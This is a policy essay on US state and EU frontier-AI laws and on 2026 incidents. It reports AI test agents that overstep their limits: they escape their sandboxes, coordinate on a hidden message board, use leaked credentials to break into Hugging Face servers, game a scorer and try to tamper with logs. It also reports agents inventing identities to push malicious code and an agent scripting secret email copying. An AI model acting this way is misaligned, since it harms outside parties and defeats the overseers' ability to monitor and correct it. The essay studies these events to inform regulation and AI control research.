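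SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as consumer protection law does for other claims. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Federal Trade Commission has long similarly held companies to their own privacy policies.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, later limited to those that also cost over $100 million to train. It would also have made developers take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages if they failed. The final bill required developers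 to undergo annual audits and to be able to shut their models down.

The duty of care is the biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer's safety plan wasn't good enough, whereas under SB 53 it would mainly ask whether the developer published a plan and followed it. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but usually only after someone is hurt.

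Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting. The law he signed a year later has the same two features, which suggests he was more willing to accept a narrow law when it required less. He had also received new advice by then. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that a working group he convened after the veto recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities.

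### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the behavior suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That wording comes closer than California's to describing the hospital's agent, but a few changed urgency ratings would probably still be too minor to report.

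Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment, signed in March 2026, replaced the original definitions with California's and dropped the ban on deployment. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

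The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their main owners and pay the costs of a new office that runs the scheme. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's existing regulator of banks and insurers. It can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the duties could become more detailed without another vote in the legislature.

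Illinois passed SB 315 with votes from both parties, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the law's audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws of the other two states.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

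| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation by the European Commission |
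| Extra threshold for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

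### The EU AI Act

The European Union based its AI Act on product safety law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and set the strictest conditions for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, as ChatGPT and similar products became popular.

The added rules apply regardless of a model's intended purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute thresholds applies here, but the Commission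 can partly compensate by designating models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, a power the three US states lack.

### The gap before release

Product law usually starts to apply when a company puts something on the market, but an AI agent can do harm while the company is still testing it.

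Huijts, a lawyer writing for The Platform Law Blog, argues that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the AI Act, so it may not cover an incident in a test environment. The Act's text largely supports him, since Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions aren't excluded, but the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and a model escaping its test environment hardly fits that definition. Huijts also argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to manage certain risks, has limited application to an AI model that isn't part of the service.

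The Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow the gap somewhat. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and it expects developers of models with systemic risk to manage that risk from then on, including before release. It also counts an internal model as on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. But a model that a company keeps solely for its own research is more likely to escape the Act, even though AI systems that speed up AI research are a large part of Amodei's concern.

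The US state laws regulate more of what happens inside the laboratory. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. Large developers must plan for the possibility that an internal model will circumvent oversight, and must send the state a summary of their assessments of such risks, normally every three months. Incident reports must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state, even if they never release it.

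These rules still leave gaps. The quarterly summaries describe the developer's own assessments, and detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer deploys it. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it may not reach a model that a Californian laboratory does not release. The narrow definitions of an incident can also exclude serious events, possibly including the July 2026 breach.

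### Are the laws premature?

Critics argue that lawmakers are imposing costs before they understand the risks. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. According to National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation only days before Hochul signed the act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override all three laws.

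The provisions address much of the complaint about cost. The heavier duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, and according to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers can meet the reporting duty for new models with the documents they normally publish at release. The three states use nearly identical definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet all three. Each state can also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits.

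The complaint about timing is weaker for reporting and whistleblower rules than for most regulation, because these rules help governments find out how serious the risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider gathering this information one of the main purposes of regulating frontier AI now. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the catastrophic scenarios, support both kinds of rule.

Critics have a better case against the thresholds. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could soon cover models well behind the frontier while missing efficient ones that are more dangerous. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

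### Do the laws stop anything?

Other critics say that the laws produce paperwork without preventing harm. None of the three states gives officials clear power to block a dangerous model. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and a developer that had promised to pause under certain conditions could drop the promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

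These laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties and help outsiders discover when a company breaks those duties. An engineer who sees her employer skip a required test can tell the attorney general, and the company can't lawfully punish her for it. A false statement by the company about the test would be a separate violation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification.

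But the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully. Bank and nuclear supervisors have much greater powers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that they can demand almost any document, question staff, attend internal meetings and choose how to respond to what they learn.

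Some lawmakers and AI companies want to go further by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules for US securities brokers and inspects them under federal oversight. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, sees some appeal in the comparison. It calls the risks from frontier models, including loss of control, "very much real" and says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

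A proposal in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers to such a body's rules but give foreign companies no vote on them. Such a body could update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But it would also give the companies a large role in writing their own rules, a concern people already have about voluntary safety frameworks.

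## The 2026 agent incidents: security failure or alignment failure

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a company without orders. No one had seen agents do this when California lawmakers wrote SB 53. People have since explained the attack as a security failure, an alignment failure or both, and their explanation affects what they want developers and governments to do next.

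### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. For the test, it had switched off many of the safeguards its public products use, to see what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

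The agents got out of their sandboxes through a shared service for installing software, where they found previously unknown flaws that gave them a route to the internet. They also used the service to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's technical report dates the first request for help to 12 May, during training, and internet access through the service to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the agents' message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

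By the next day, the agents had built a new message board and found another way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might host datasets with answers to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

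On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company didn't know whose it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced its role the next day.

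Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, including by trying to tamper with logs.

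Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answers, because they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. But to recover, Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*.

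### Missing precautions

Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for inadequate precautions. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the research team at the security company Recorded Future, accepts that the test may have required switching off the models' safeguards. But it argues that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing resources and automatic shutdown when an agent crossed a boundary. The agents' techniques were largely familiar from human attacks, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered came from failed attempts.

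Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the July breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

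OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the software service. The company also didn't run its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The decision on 27 June is stronger evidence against the company, because its staff had an alert and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

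Old standards limit what an attacker can reach after finding a flaw, which is why security teams separate networks and credentials. Thallam is therefore probably right about the July breach, although a defender of OpenAI could object that these standards don't tell anyone where an undiscovered flaw is. The same standards are less certain to hold against a model that is much better at finding flaws.

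Some critics reject the idea of a rogue agent. *The 'War Games' Problem*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that the phrase makes the companies seem helpless, and that developers who don't specify what a program may not do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every available way to reach its goal. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some of them had identified the limits before crossing them.

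### What better containment leaves untouched

One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face from both agents but would not have made either more likely to stay within its task.

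People who see an alignment failure also point to how the model learned this behaviour. In training, a model gets a reward when it completes a task, which makes whatever it did more likely next time. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate.

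Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute provide better evidence for the alignment reading in one respect, because the agents did not have to escape containment to reach the internet. The institute deliberately gave them internet access for a hacking evaluation and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In August it reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to get the change approved,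 but a human maintainer refused it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. A model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. As in the OpenAI tests, the agent couldn't do the task as intended and used a method its developer hadn't authorised.

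However, the agents were mostly trying to do well on tests that OpenAI had given them, and the evidence doesn't show that they had a hidden purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software from its public products.

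That last result is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it isn't enough for a large test. The New Indian Express reports that about 700 agents cooperated in the attack. With the same hundredfold reduction, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent that shared working credentials could have helped many others.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's revised position

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the breach. But they disagree that the problem only requires applying 30-year-old methods to something new. Controlling agents from outside, which they and others call AI control, remains unsolved, and they expect it to fall behind unless companies and governments invest in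 it.

They also agree with AI safety researchers that new technical and policy measures are urgent. But they think an additional dollar would do more good spent on control than on alignment, which has received most of the money and attention. They want research on controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

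A simple calculation shows why both kinds of work matter. Suppose agents try to leave their sandbox in 1% of a million runs, and the sandbox stops 99% of the attempts. About 100 attempts would succeed. Developers could reduce that to ten by making either the attempts or the sandbox's failures ten times rarer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the second improvement to be easier. They may be right for current systems, since OpenAI had left easy precautions unused. But the sandbox's failure rate is likely to rise as agents become better at hacking, and a shared message board lets every agent use a route that one has found.

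Kapoor and Narayanan concede three mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how unevenly AI improves across skills, so they underestimated how quickly it could get better at hacking.

The first two concessions weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's original case for translation of institutions. If laboratories can cause harm before they release a product, and don't reliably protect others from it, regulators who deal only with products in use will act too late. Kapoor and Narayanan now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, including during development. This still fits their broader position, because banks and hospitals face such standards too, but it is a more demanding policy than focusing on deployment.

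They still maintain their main disagreement with the safety community, which they argue treats rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. They would instead identify specific dangers, beginning with cyberattacks, and build defences against each. This approach is easier for existing agencies to adopt, though it depends on someone identifying a danger in time.

Control also depends on noticing when it has failed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with the models. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI's staff repaired the shared service and restarted the tests while the leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand what the message board was. The New Indian Express also reports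 that agents later obtained the credentials for a security monitoring tool, so an organisation can't assume that its monitoring is out of an agent's reach.

### The breach in four vocabularies

OpenAI would have faced different requirements in each field, and Hugging Face would have had different options. Medical law didn't apply to the test, so it appears in the table as an analogy.

| | Required beforehand | Who would have to report | Who would have a remedy | What it can't describe |
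|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Isolation, limited permissions and monitoring, mostly under voluntary standards | The victim, if attackers took personal data; by custom, anyone who finds a software flaw | Hugging Face, by closing the flaws and asking the police to investigate | Why the agents attacked, and whether the model would do it elsewhere |
| Medicine | An approved trial plan, informed consent, cautious early stages and rules for stopping | The company running the trial | The regulator, by halting the trial; injured participants, by suing | A product that leaves the trial and acts on outsiders |
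| Consumer and product law | Reasonable care and truthful marketing | Usually nobody | Hugging Face, mainly through a negligence claim | A dangerous tendency that has not yet hurt or misled anyone |
| SB 53 | A published safety plan that also covers internal models | OpenAI, if the event met the law's narrow definition | The state, through its attorney general | Costly damage that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe |

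Software security practices handled the software flaws well. OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the shared service on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and another later received a CVE number. But the model's habit of looking for such flaws when a task was too hard received no such number. Reporting duties also fall oddly, because data breach laws mostly apply to the organisation that held the data. Hugging Face therefore had more reason to worry about them than OpenAI did.

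Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Computer-crime laws generally require a person to have accessed a system intentionally, so they are hard to apply when nobody at the company decided to break in, though a negligence claim doesn't depend on such a decision.

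Medicine has the most useful rules for running a risky test. A research ethics board would have asked what could happen to outsiders, because Hugging Face, unlike a patient in a trial, never agreed to take part. Large drug trials often have an independent committee that can recommend stopping, whereas OpenAI left that decision on 27 June to staff on call. The agents' reasoning allowance was similar to a dose, because agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A cautious trial would have increased the allowance in steps and paused when agents began probing the sandbox.

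US drug companies generally have to report serious, unexpected reactions in a trial to the FDA within 15 days. A similar rule for AI tests could have required OpenAI to report the activity it saw in May. The rule would have to count damage to an outside company's computers as a serious reaction, a much broader definition than medicine uses.

Because OpenAI had not sold the research model, Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence, which limits recovery of purely financial losses. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that liability rules fail when thousands of interactions between agents jointly cause harm. In July, however, one company ran all the agents, so a court wouldn't need to know which message led to which intrusion. The argument would be much stronger if several companies' agents had collaborated.

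SB 53 comes closest to describing the agents' behaviour, but its reporting duty may not have applied. Nobody was injured, so the duty could apply only through the provision on models that deceive their developers. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Lawyers could argue about whether the scorer was part of the developer's controls and whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

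They could also argue about when OpenAI discovered the incident. If it did so on 20 July, the fifteen-day reporting deadline was 4 August, long after OpenAI had told the public. The deadline would have been about 10 June, a month before the attack, if the internal team's observation in late May counted as discovery. A report then could have been far more valuable, but the law gives a developer little reason to look closely at an ambiguous sign.

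Even a required report may not lead to an explanation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would partly fill this gap. An emergency order under the bill would require a company to preserve its model's weights and records for forensic review, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. Describing the incident in any of the four vocabularies would not have automatically given Hugging Face access to that evidence.

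### Do failures appear while they are small?

Kapoor and Narayanan believe the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. On this view, dangerous behaviour becomes visible while AI systems are still far from causing serious harm, which gives people time to respond. The July agents crashed a server, left thousands of traces and were bad at hiding them. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small.

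Less reassuringly, agents had already shown the same behaviour in May and June, on an even smaller scale. OpenAI's staff saw parts of it but didn't recognise its importance until agents had broken into another company. An early warning helps only if someone understands it and has the authority to act, and OpenAI didn't reliably meet either condition. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge part of this problem when they say it remains to be seen whether companies will change their behaviour.

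People can only discuss failures that someone has noticed, so a list of them can't show that all failures are visible. Searching old records for failures that everyone missed is a better test. OpenAI did this with millions of runs and found cheating and unauthorised communication in training that it had not previously understood. In September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. These cases suggest that small failures are common, but that developers often find them late.

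Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident is a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might hide their actions better, and many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make the monitors that read their reasoning less useful. The July attack shows that some agents already try to alter evidence when they expect a program to check it. But the attack was conspicuous, and it doesn't establish whether future agents will get better at hiding their actions or reasoning.

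In August 2025, Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argued that organisations could supervise agents with many of the techniques they use for people, and would learn by trial and error. That prediction has held up only in part. The article expected some organisations to supervise their agents badly, so the breach doesn't refute it. But the organisation that failed was a leading AI developer, which should have been among the best prepared.

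### What later evidence could settle

Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends partly on how long the loss has to last. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control roughly as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The incident plausibly met that definition for several days, because OpenAI could not constrain agents whose activity it didn't understand. It didn't meet the stricter definition in the 2026 Safety Report, because OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the model once it understood what was happening.

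The incidents show that current agents can carry out a long attack that nobody ordered, that a leading developer failed to take precautions it already knew about, and that training can reward the habits behind such an attack. They don't show that a more capable system would seek power for its own sake. Some agents started collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which resembles an early step in safety researchers' threat models. But the agents were still working on a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they had plans beyond it.

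Outside investigators could learn much more with better access. The New Indian Express says that the METR and Redwood team had no access to the model itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wants them to retrain models without particular parts of the training data. If removing a few faulty tasks made the behaviour disappear, the fault would look like an ordinary engineering defect. The alignment reading would be considerably stronger if the behaviour came back after many different changes to training.

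Companies can test the security reading. If it is right, properly isolated and monitored agents should stay contained as they become more capable, and outside testers who try to help them escape should usually fail. Repeated escapes from well-defended environments would be evidence against it, as would the discovery that agents had hidden their actions from human reviewers for months.

Incidents in everyday use are also informative, because developers can't blame them on a test with the safeguards off. Eurasia Review notes that several of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October happened during regular use, with minimal harm. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If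 so, training intended to improve security created a new alignment problem.

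## Whether the choice of words changes what governments do

People who describe an AI incident as a breach, a defect or a loss of control often hope the description will influence officials. They may be assuming either that familiar terms make governments more likely to act or that the terms affect which risks governments pay attention to.

Describing an AI safety concern in familiar policy terms could bring quick action on one risk while drawing attention away from another. If a hospital reports a problem with its AI scheduling agent as a data breach, an agency may respond within days because it already has staff and procedures for breaches. But its staff will probably investigate password security rather than the model.

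### The institutes renamed in 2025

In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announces a new team that will work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse.

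Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would also drop its focus on "the risks of AI". The report was wrong, or at least too broad. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. But he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the government must not ignore this.

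The AI Security Institute's later work is consistent with the letter. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. In 2026, it ran the hacking tests in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission covers the risks of advanced AI in general, not only crime and national security.

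The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. It would also assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Biden administration, which launched the institute in 2023, had also planned for it to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, a task missing from the 2025 list.

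The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name. According to the statement, the centre should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens. Even so, the centre included misaligned objectives in its January 2026 request for advice on securing agents.

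### Did the new names cause the changes?

In the United States, the political decision came before the institute's change of name. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed the term "AI safety" from its instructions to the institute's research partners. Lutnick announced the new name almost three months later.

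The British case is less clear. Kyle announced the new name days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, where Britain had declined to sign the declaration. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the government's press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name partly described what the staff were already doing. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new crime team.

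Observers also disagreed about whether renaming the American institute changed its priorities. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a more favourable view, that the institute's core mission continues under a new name. The centre's list of tasks supports both views, because it kept its testing role and gained several tasks that serve American competitiveness.

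A name could still have later effects, for example on who applies to work at an institute or which projects its staff propose. Two cases aren't enough to measure such effects. Institutes in Canada and Japan kept the word "safety", but their governments also had different priorities, so comparing them with institutes that dropped the word would not isolate the effect of the name.

Britain's move to security excluded bias, a present and well-documented harm, while alignment research gained a new fund. This contradicts one prediction made by critics of translation, that familiar terms will exclude speculative concerns such as loss of control.

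The new name did not guarantee the American centre political support either. In 2026, Leicht still called it "embattled" in *The Flood*. He describes a draft bill in Congress that would strengthen and fund the centre but also override many state AI laws.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely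 various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment their ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). It did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

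*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online response to the experiments, makes the general claim in its title. The experiments support that claim for public opinion, at least shortly after people read the news. But a legislature has limited time and a research agency has a limited budget, so neither can take on another concern as easily as a person can.

Critics mostly worry about that kind of competition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They report that critics think bills such as California's SB 1047 steered American policy debate towards speculative threats. They also note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament.

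These examples show that extinction warnings reached politicians, but they don't show that present harms got less attention as a result. The EU adopted its AI Act the year after von der Leyen's speech, and many of the Act's rules cover present uses such as hiring software. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes, in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047.

### Which warnings the public responds to

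Extinction warnings could be a poor way to win support, even if they don't distract people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

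Their method ranks messages against one another without a control group that saw none, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message persuades people or puts them off. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. People in focus groups, for example, cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

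The evidence from events is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. A year later, however, an extinction warning attracted far more attention than a concrete incident. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) says his claims prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown.

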